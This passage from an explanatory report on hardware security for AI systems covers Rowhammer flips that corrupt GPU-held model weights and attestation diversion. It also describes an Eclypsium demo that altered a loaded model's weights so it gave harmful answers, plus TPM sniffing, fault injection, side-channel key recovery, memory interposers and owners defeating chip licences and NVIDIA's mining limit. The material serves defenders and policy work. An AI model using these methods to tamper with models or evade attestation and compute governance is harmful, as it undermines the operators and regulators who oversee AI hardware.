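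Researchers at the University of Toronto tested four NVIDIA workstation cards that use GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 changed bits per gigabyte with error correction off. The same team's first GPU attack, a year earlier, changed 16 bits per gigabyte. On the A6000, the researchers then gained full control of the host computer.

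After that first attack, in July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction. This stores extra bits with each small piece of data so the card can correct one changed bit and detect two. Three changed bits can look like a different single-bit error, so the card changes the data to another wrong value without detecting the mistake.

With error correction on, attacking one part of the A6000's memory for a day caused 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. An attacker who needs an undetected error would therefore usually crash the card several times first, and an operator who watches the error counters would have a good chance of noticing. The researchers recommend watching these counters, and they advise against sharing a card between customers or running untrusted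 programs on it.

The test covered older-generation workstation cards. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs for AI use a different kind of memory, so the results do not directly apply to them.

Where bits can be flipped, an attacker may not need control of the host to damage a model. The Toronto researchers' earlier work cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing a single bit, as Osborne (2026) recalls in *AI’s hidden attack surface*. The reason is the way computers store the weights. In a common 16-bit format, some of the bits hold an exponent, and changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶:

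0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

One huge value can swamp everything the following layers compute, while the file on disk still matches the manifest.

### A true report from the wrong machine

An attestation report can be genuine and still mislead its recipient. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI service. The hospital's computer opens an encrypted connection, asks for a report, and sends the records only if the report lists the approved software. Many services combine the connection and the report in a protocol called attested TLS, which is based on TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections.

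In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to a machine they control. A fresh random number in the request does not prevent this, because the attacker can pass it on to a genuine machine and return that machine's new answer. The hospital's computer then checks a correct report about one machine but encrypts the records for another.

A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying a report to the connection that carries it, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The attack is possible because the protocol establishes which software is running but not which server the client has reached.

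The attacker needs to control part of the network route and one compromised machine, but does not have to break into the server that the hospital meant to use. Affected products include Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. One of the flaws is rated "high" severity. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is now writing a standard for such connections, using formal verification to prove mathematically that the design has certain properties.

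The robot's manufacturer has an easier problem than a cloud customer because it can record each robot's public key at the factory. The warehouse's server can then accept a report for robot 12 only if robot 12's key both signed the report and secured the connection. A customer of a large cloud service usually has no list of the chips that might send a report. The provider could publish one, but the customer would then have to trust the provider to keep it accurate, and attestation was meant to avoid that kind of trust.

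### Changing a model after it has loaded

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration that exploits the gap between checking and use in a large AI model. NVIDIA took part as a partner, according to Garland (2026) in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*. The researchers remotely changed the model's weights after it had loaded. In one case the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and in another it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack took less than a minute and users had no sign of it, according to 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

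*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a report that describes "an integrity gap" between the files that passed the check and the state that produces the answers. This gap applies to system prompts as well as weights. Small changes may be the most dangerous because they are harder to notice than a complete failure, such as the one in the single-bit test. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) repeats the report's example of a coding model that could start to recommend an unsafe software package now and then.

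The demonstration assumes the attacker already has enough privilege to write to the model's memory. It shows what the attacker can do with that privilege but doesn't present a new way to gain it. The attacker who changed the robot's speed limit at 9:00 could have changed its model in the same way. According to Geller, the host computer is the easiest target because its operating system and graphics drivers have some control over the running model.

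Eclypsium sells a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It briefed the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Two independent hardware experts accepted the findings. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs and a form of protection for them, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA's hardware.

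NVIDIA's reply is reasonable for a server with memory protection switched on and up to date. An outsider who has taken over the operating system would then also need a flaw like those in AMD's protection. Many AI servers do not use these protections, and on those servers a signed manifest would not reveal the change. An operator could look for the change by periodically hashing the weights in memory or asking the model test questions with known answers, although the test might miss a targeted change that affects only other questions.

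### When AI looks for the flaws

Specialists took months or years to find most of these flaws. If finding them took less effort, all code in the trusted computing base would be at greater risk. An editorial highlighted in NYU CCS's *Caution* (2026) argues that the cost of hacking a target has already fallen so sharply that defenders should consider more resilient designs. A draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) calls AI models a powerful tool for both attackers and defenders.

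In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model researchers used to attack HAWK, because it considered the model far better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

An AI can threaten start-up checks without finding new flaws. A published fix often reveals the bug, and an attacker can then target machines that haven't been patched. Installing the fix may take days for a website but has taken years for boot managers, and a flaw in code built into the silicon stays for the life of the chip. AI may also introduce flaws earlier, during chip design. NYU CCS describes a study led by Jason Blocklove in which AI tools helped create hidden defects in chip designs that could leak data or give an attacker remote access.

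One response is to trust less code. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every 100,000 lines contain one exploitable flaw on average. Linux, with 13 million lines, would then have about 130. SeCloak's small kernel, with 15,000 lines, would have 0.15, which means that most kernels of that size would have none. If an attacker finds each existing flaw with probability p, and λ is the average number of flaws, the chance of finding at least one is about:

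1 − e^(−λp)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Linux | Small kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 0.15% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 1.5% |
| 100% | Almost 100% | 14% |

The real figure for Linux would be lower, since any one machine uses only part of its code. The comparison still shows why size matters more as attackers improve. Even an attacker who can find every flaw fails against most small kernels, because most of them have no flaws. The defender can also run the same AI tools first, and searching 15,000 lines takes much less work than searching 13 million.

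A mathematical proof can rule out bugs that a search might miss. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines, does what its specification says. This rules out common bugs such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs may reduce that effort considerably.

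The proof covers only the kernel and its specification. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct. A verified kernel would not have protected against EntrySign, which could change what the processor's instructions do, or against a program that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. It also would not have caught PKfail, where the code worked correctly but used a key that was no longer secret.

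In the robot, the motor controller is the best candidate for such a proof because its firmware is short and can run on a simple processor that shares no memory with the model. Nobody has a comparable proof for the Linux system and graphics drivers that run the 8-billion-parameter model, so the manufacturer should expect attackers to find flaws there and make sure the speed limit does not depend on that software.

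## What can someone with physical access do?

A person who can open the robot's case can defeat the speed limit without attacking any software. The motors respond to whatever controller powers them. Someone could replace the manufacturer's motor controller with an ordinary one that has no limit, or leave the original in place and wire the motors to a second controller. The robot would still pass secure boot, and its attestation report would still be correct, because neither check covers the wiring.

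The manufacturer can make this harder by giving the motor controller its own key, so that the main processor can detect if someone removes it. But an attacker can leave the original controller connected to respond to the processor's checks while another one drives the motors. Building the controller and motor into one sealed unit forces the attacker to replace the motor too, which a small workshop could still do. A simpler option is for the warehouse to measure the robot's speed with sensors along the aisles, which rewiring the robot doesn't affect.

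The attacker could even replace the whole computer and run any model. This wouldn't reveal the robot's secrets, such as the key that decrypts the 16 GB model and the key that identifies the robot to the warehouse's server. To obtain those, or to run altered software on the original computer, the attacker has to defeat the chips' protections. Researchers have done this by listening on the wires between chips, disturbing a chip so that it skips a check, measuring a chip while it uses a key, and placing a circuit board between a processor and its memory.

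### Listening on the wires to a TPM

A TPM releases a sealed key only if its registers show that the machine has loaded the expected software. Probing the wires between the TPM and the processor doesn't change those registers, so the TPM still sends the key. If the key crosses the circuit board unencrypted, the probe can record it.

Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico* reports that a YouTuber known as stacksmashing used a board costing less than $10 to read the master key for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, in 43 seconds. According to Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024), the laptop was a ThinkPad about ten years old, and Lenovo had left an unused connector footprint on its motherboard that made the wires carrying the key easy to reach. The attacker also needs the disk, or time to copy it.

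Newer software doesn't necessarily help. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) describes the same attack on a Dell business laptop with Windows 11 and a TPM 2.0 chip. NVISO chose that laptop because most corporate laptops with a separate TPM are set up the same way. The TPM 2.0 standard lets the chip and the processor encrypt the sensitive values they exchange, but NVISO found that Microsoft doesn't use this feature. Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* compared BitLocker with five Linux-based alternatives and concluded that this encryption "simply isn't used in practice".

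A laptop's owner can add a PIN that the TPM requires before it releases the key, but the robot has nobody to enter a PIN each time it starts. Its manufacturer could instead have the secure element and the main processor encrypt their traffic with a shared key, but then the processor needs a protected place to store its copy of that key. Many newer computers avoid the exposed wires by putting the TPM inside the processor, so an attacker needs a different method.

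### Making a chip skip a check

In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip for a tiny fraction of a second, for example by dropping its supply voltage, applying an electromagnetic pulse or shining a laser on it. A well-timed disturbance can make the processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. If the skipped instruction was part of the signature check, unapproved code can start even though the cryptography and the program are both correct.

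Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers and chips, offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from its RP2350 within a month. The RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller with secure boot and circuits that detect voltage glitches, and the company had stored the secret in the chip's one-time-programmable memory. When nobody succeeded, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and received four valid entries. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid all four in full. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

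| Researcher | Method | Effect | Remedy when the results came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the power to the one-time-programmable memory | Turns debugging back on, which exposes the secret | A new version of the chip |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Runs unsigned code after a restart | A setting that disables one type of restart |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | Makes the signature check examine a different, genuine file | A new version of the chip |
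| IOActive | Ion beam | Reads stored bits in combined pairs | Storing secrets in a coded form |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Unlocks protected parts of the memory | Turning off the USB bootloader |

The glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. They did not react to the laser or the electromagnetic pulses, which disturb only a small part of the chip. Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in one run, and the cost of laser attacks. Courdesses built the laser equipment at home, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such systems at less than €1,000. The ion beam attack, by contrast, takes days and requires specialised semiconductor equipment, according to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*.

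These figures leave out the work of finding the attack. Muench's took several months and involved many dead ends, although someone following the published account could reproduce the attack much faster.

Games consoles are a harder test because their makers expect the owner to attack them. Hackers defeated the security of Microsoft's Xbox 360 in 2011 by disturbing its reset signal. Its successor, the Xbox One, came out in 2013, and nobody broke its first start-up code for about 12 years. That code runs on a security processor inside a custom AMD chip. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, explains that Microsoft could replace every other important layer of software after an attack, but not this code, because it is part of the silicon.

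Markus Gaasedelen's talk presented an attack called Bliss, which uses two voltage glitches in one start-up. One stops the processor from switching on its memory protection, and the other makes it jump to data that the attacker supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that each glitch works about 1% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 success in 10,000 attempts

At five seconds per attempt, 10,000 attempts would take about 14 hours and have a 63% chance of at least one success. Microsoft had added random delays to make the attack harder to time, and finding settings that worked took millions of trial runs. But Gaasedelen owned the console and could leave a machine to restart it all day without supervision. Someone who buys a robot could do the same, and could practise on a second one.

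An attacker with physical access to an early Xbox One gained complete control of its security processor before it checked any signature. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) calls this "an impressive feat". Microsoft can't fix the affected consoles because the flaw is in the hardware.

Voltage glitches have also worked against the security processor inside AMD's PC and server processors. In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used them on server chips to extract the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys. *faulTPM* (2023), by Hans Niklas Jacob and colleagues, used them to extract secrets from the TPM that AMD builds into its processors, so even a TPM without exposed wires can be vulnerable. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, lists in its references an AMD bulletin on voltage attacks against those machines.

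Courdesses aimed the laser at the back of the chip after grinding away part of its package. Chip makers are adding defences. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into its Versal Gen 2 silicon.

### Measuring a chip while it signs

A secure element never sends out its private key, but using the key takes time and power and produces a faint electromagnetic signal. If any of these varies with the key, someone who measures it may be able to work out the key. This is a side-channel attack, and it leaves the chip's software unchanged.

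Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found such a leak in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. It affects ECDSA, a common signature method. To sign a file with hash h using the private key d, the chip picks a fresh random number k, calculates a number r from k, and then computes:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here N is a fixed public number, and "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by N. The signature consists of r and s, which anyone may see. Multiplying both sides by k and rearranging gives:

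d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Everything on the right except k is public, so learning k for a single signature reveals the private key. The time Infineon's chips took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with k. The chips disguised k by multiplying it by another random number, but Roche could recover the disguised value from the timing and then try the possible multipliers.

The demonstration used a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. An attacker would need the device for a few minutes to open it and record its signals with a half-millimetre coil of wire. Recovering the secret key then took about 24 hours of computing, and Roche estimates that better software would take less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about another €30,000, but believes the attack doesn't need it.

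Finding the flaw took two years. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat the work in two weeks with a home-made probe. The team captured the revealing signal but ran out of time before recovering a key. Repeating a published attack is therefore much easier than discovering one, but it still takes specialists.

Roche observed the same leak in Infineon's TPMs and in the OPTIGA Trust M, the secure element in Thistle's instructions for the BeagleY-AI board, but did not extract a key from those chips. Infineon has corrected its software library, and NinjaLab, Roche's company, says YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not affected.

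If the robot's secure element had this flaw, an attacker could copy its identity key and make another computer pass as robot 12. The flaw would not let the attacker approve a new model, because the robot holds no key that can sign a manifest.

Designers can reduce these leaks by making every calculation take the same time for every key and by adding random values that hide the pattern. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* invites people to attack encryption the company has hardened this way. In its own tests, the company found no strong correlation between the chip's power use and the correct key. That is encouraging, but the company had to lower its own estimates after the first challenge.

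### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

AI servers encrypt the memory of protected virtual machines, so a person who attaches instruments to the memory sees only scrambled data. The encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors works roughly like this:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The formula has no term for time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an old ciphertext stays valid for as long as the key does. Security engineers call this a lack of freshness.

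Suppose Sharma's hospital system keeps its maximum dose of vincristine in such memory, and an attacker has put an interposer between the processor and the memory:

1. The memory holds the encrypted value 1.5.
2. A regulator halves the limit, so the TEE encrypts 0.75 and sends it to the same address.
3. The interposer prevents the memory from storing it.
4. The TEE later reads the address and decrypts the old value, 1.5, without an error.

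A processor can detect this with a hash tree over its memory, like the one for the robot's model, if it keeps the top hash inside the chip. Every write then changes a hash at each level. With memory blocks of 64 bytes, a simple binary tree needs 23 levels for 512 MB and 34 for 1 TB. Intel's earlier protection for PCs guaranteed freshness but handled only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version gave up that guarantee to reach 1 TB. Keysight (2025) adds that the encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second.

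Four attacks since 2025 exploit these gaps. All of them require both control of the host's software and a device on the memory bus. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and SGX is an Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | $50 | Access to SGX memory and false SEV-SNP reports |
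| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key that can sign TDX reports |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 in parts | Access to TDX memory and false TDX reports |

The Battering RAM device behaves like ordinary wiring while the machine starts, so start-up checks don't detect it. A switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that on AMD's SEV-SNP, the attacker can replay another virtual machine's state to bypass attestation measurements.

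WireTap reads the traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics. They extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

TEE.fail extended this method to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built one for less than $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. They attacked a program that signs with ECDSA. While calculating with k, the program looks up values in a table, and the digits of k determine which ones. The interposer captures only ciphertext, but a given value always produces the same ciphertext, so the attacker can tell which entry the program read. The researchers recovered k this way from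 a single signature, and the equation above then gives the private key.

DDRop makes the memory reject a write and hides the error message from the processor, without needing to read anything. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it against the page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine may reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table by writing empty entries. When the interposer dropped those writes, entries the attacker had prepared stayed in place, and the attacker's virtual machine could reach any address.

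The attacker could then overwrite the launch measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and Intel's firmware signed the false report. The team could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team showed the debug attack only in TDX's default mode. The false report also works in the stricter mode.

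Someone with physical access can also restore a flash chip's old contents. Some laptops keep a counter in the chip to detect this. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer that defeats this protection on laptops with Intel and AMD processors, which lets an attacker keep guessing a Windows Hello PIN. On the AMD laptops, it works even if the flash chip has no flaw. A version counter in fuses or inside the robot's secure element avoids this weakness.

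### What a false CPU report means for a GPU

None of these interposers breaks an NVIDIA GPU's attestation key. But the GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the CPU's report is the customer's evidence that this virtual machine is genuine.

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to sign a false TDX report for a computer with no protection switched on. They then presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from this one. The combination passed NVIDIA's attestation, even though the workload, a front end for a language model, ran without any TEE.

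DDRop should allow something similar on a server with TDX, since a backdoored virtual machine can present the measurement of a trusted one. Battering RAM threatens GPU servers that use SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory. WireTap matters less here because it attacks SGX, while NVIDIA's protection uses TDX or SEV-SNP. TEE.fail does not expose AMD's attestation key, because the chip's security processor does the signing, but it can still extract keys that programs use inside the virtual machine. An attacker may not need an interposer on AMD servers, since *Mior* forged SEV-SNP reports with software alone.

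Apple's two-vendor rule helps here, because an attacker who can forge Intel's report would still need a matching one from Google's Titan chip.

### One machine or many

Some physical attacks affect only the machine the attacker tampers with. Rewiring one robot does nothing to the others, and DDRop needs an interposer in every server it attacks. Other attacks extract a key that can work anywhere.

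The clearest case is TEE.fail, in which Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel server with fully up-to-date software and could then sign reports for any computer. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home and impersonate protected machines anywhere until Intel revoked the key. Physical access may not always be necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which leaves machines insecure even when they can prove they have the latest update.

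Physical access does more damage when servers share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, kept the same master key in the protected memory of every participating server. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one server and used it to get the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data.

The robot's manufacturer can limit the damage by giving each robot its own key. Suppose it has sold 1,000 robots and an attacker can repeat EUCLEAK on their secure elements. If the robots share a key, stealing it once lets the attacker impersonate any of them. With separate keys, impersonating all 1,000 requires opening every robot and doing 24 hours of computing for each, which would take almost three years on one computer. The manufacturer can also encrypt the model with a different key on each robot, but this helps less because every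 robot contains the same model, so an attacker only needs to decrypt one copy.

A successful physical attack can also help people who never touch the hardware. The attack on the Xbox One lets the attacker decrypt every stage of the console's firmware, which others can search for bugs to exploit through software.

### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but say their products were never meant to withstand a person with instruments on the memory bus. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are "out of scope". It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to the kind of attack that Battering RAM uses. Intel (2025) also says its memory encryption doesn't cover replay by a physical interposer, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)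 left that position unchanged.

Their technical documents do state this limit, which is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded building and mainly fears hackers and other customers. The limit fits less well with how people describe the technology. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. But the provider owns the building, so it has physical access whenever it wants.

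The vendors' assumption of a trustworthy data centre fails most clearly in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it presents a valid report. Better processors may eventually protect against physical attacks, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing chips with an update.

### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

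A manufacturer can enclose the important chips in a mesh of fine wires. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a wire, and a circuit then erases the keys. The IBM 4758 used this design in the 1990s, and there are proposals to put whole AI accelerators in such enclosures.

The mesh needs power at all times, usually from a battery, because an attacker could otherwise wait until the device is off. It can also erase the keys by mistake. Driving into a cold store or hitting a loading dock may trigger a robot's sensors as an attack would, and someone then has to bring the robot back to the factory. Less sensitive sensors cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. An enclosure around only the secure element leaves the memory and the motor wires exposed.

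Tamper-evident seals are much cheaper. They show that someone has opened the case, but they don't prevent it. They help only if an inspector checks them, knows what an intact seal looks like and can tell a good copy from the original. If the warehouse inspects its robots once a month, an attacker who rewires one the day after an inspection has almost a month before the next one.

The main defence for servers is a guarded site with locked racks, cameras and records of who enters. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people it might not stop: dishonest technicians, someone who plants an interposer during shipping, and authorities who can legally compel access. The DDRop attack requires only one brief visit, and the attacker can then work remotely.

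A remote customer also has to know that the server is at a guarded site. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine runs in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks, and that some also plan to accept reports only from listed processors in secure places. Such a list would block a key from a server in someone's garage, but not an insider who attacks a listed server.

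The robot works in a building with hundreds of employees, contractors and visitors, so its owner can't guard it like a server. The best protection is probably to keep as few valuable secrets as possible on the robot and to give each robot its own key, which the warehouse can revoke.

### What a security certificate covers

Independent laboratories test secure elements under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The evaluation includes a vulnerability assessment with five levels, written AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory tries to attack the chip and scores each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. At level 5, the chip has to withstand high-scoring attacks. Sellers often quote a broader grade, the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which also reflects how carefully the manufacturer designed and documented the chip, so a buyer can't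 tell from a high EAL alone how well the chip resists a laser attack.

The US government's FIPS 140 standard grades cryptographic devices from level 1 to level 4, partly on how well the enclosure protects against tampering. Level 2 requires seals or other features that reveal tampering, and level 3 adds circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and to react to abnormal voltage and temperature.

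A chip that has passed these demanding tests is much harder to attack than the RP2350, which costs about a dollar. But Infineon's flawed library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for the other chips, and none of them led to a fix. Roche needed a few minutes with the device and equipment that a small company can afford. Passing an evaluation is useful evidence because it shows that skilled people attacked the chip for a limited time and failed, but there may still be an attack they didn't think of.

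A certificate also applies to a particular version. When NinjaLab announced EUCLEAK, Infineon had a corrected library that, to NinjaLab's knowledge, had not yet passed an evaluation. A customer whose contracts require certified parts might have had to choose between a certified chip with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate. In that position, the robot's manufacturer would do better to install the correction, since attackers can also read the published paper.

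## Can the hardware bind its own owner?

Secure boot usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The warehouse's owner wants its robots to reject altered software, so it locks the doors, installs updates and reports anything suspicious. The same chips can also enforce someone else's rules on the owner. If a safety regulator sets the limit of 1.5 m/s, but the owner wants the robots to drive at 3 m/s and deliver more crates, the owner becomes the attacker that secure boot has to stop.

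Unlike a thief, an owner can keep the robot for years, hire specialists, and decline any update that fixes a flaw they are exploiting. Guards and locked racks are the main defence for AI servers, but when the owner is the attacker, they keep inspectors out. The security of Microsoft's Xbox One withstood its owners' attacks for about 12 years, but those owners mostly wanted to run games and other software, and a government that cannot legally buy AI chips has far more to gain from breaking hardware security.

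### Licences that expire

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. Each licence has a number, names one chip and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, so it expires after a certain amount of work rather than on a set date.

1. The chip completes secure boot. Its signed firmware contains the regulator's public key.
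2. The firmware finds a stored licence. It checks the signature, the chip's ID, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. It records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it has another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that is:

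10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can email a list of chip IDs to the regulator and copy the licences across by hand. A smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out.

Keeping a record of used licences is difficult when the owner is the attacker. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Fuses prevent this, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, a chip that has to last five years needs licences that each last at least 18 days. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so every restart uses another fuse. Longer licences save fuses but let a smuggled chip run longer. The chip could instead request fresh approval at each start,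 which needs no record of old licences but makes every restart depend on the regulator.

An owner could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, or tamper with the signals that drive the meter. If the chip still accepts a flawed firmware version, the owner can keep that version indefinitely. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old ones and can no longer load old firmware.

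According to Petrie, public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 already has the signature checks and rollback protection this needs, and a robust firmware version might take six months to develop. NVIDIA would have to cooperate, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat this version, but expects them to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

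In a later design, Petrie spreads the licence check across the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes up to 10,000 small blocks, each of which verifies licences and controls one piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker could no longer bypass licensing by disabling a single check. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against glitching and side-channel attacks.

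### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict how owners use its chips. In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with people who used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed and that NVIDIA would sell separate cards to miners. The RTX 3060's driver, the software that operates the card from the PC, would detect Ethereum mining and slow it down without slowing games.

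NVIDIA's Bryan Del Rizzo said miners could not get around the RTX 3060's mining limit by replacing the driver, because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware protected the limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Anti-Mining Feature Goes Beyond Driver Version* (2021).

The card went on sale on 25 February. In mid-March, NVIDIA released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Because this driver could pass the handshake, miners did not have to break it. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports NVIDIA's explanation that the driver contained code meant for internal development.

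NVIDIA withdrew the test driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that copies were easy to find elsewhere online. A later driver restored the limit, but miners who had the test driver had no reason to install the new one.

NVIDIA then built a revised limit into almost every card in the series. In August 2021, NiceHash, a mining software company, found a way to reach 70% of full mining speed. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole files from NVIDIA and threatened to publish them unless it removed the limit. In May 2022, NiceHash reached 100% on all but two of the limited models, and an outside test confirmed it (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*).

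NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to make it harder for NVIDIA to respond, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The two remaining models had a third version of the limit, and NiceHash soon achieved a 90% unlock on those as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. That September, Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

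A licence for AI chips would be easier to enforce in some ways. The mining limit had to distinguish mining from every other calculation a card might do, whereas a licence only determines whether the chip may run. Petrie therefore expects a licence to be simpler to build. The licence check would also run in firmware on the chip, while part of the mining limit was in a driver on the owner's PC.

The release of the test driver is the most worrying part of the story for AI chips. Developers need firmware without the limit for testing, and if a signed copy leaks, it unlocks every chip that accepts it. NVIDIA could restrict each test version to particular chips, as OpenTitan's manifest allows. NiceHash also had to find its method only once, and could then send it to every customer as an app. A software attack on chip licences could spread in the same way.

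The full unlock came about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale. A similar delay would still have some value for AI chips, because each generation is useful for the most advanced models for only about three to four years.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

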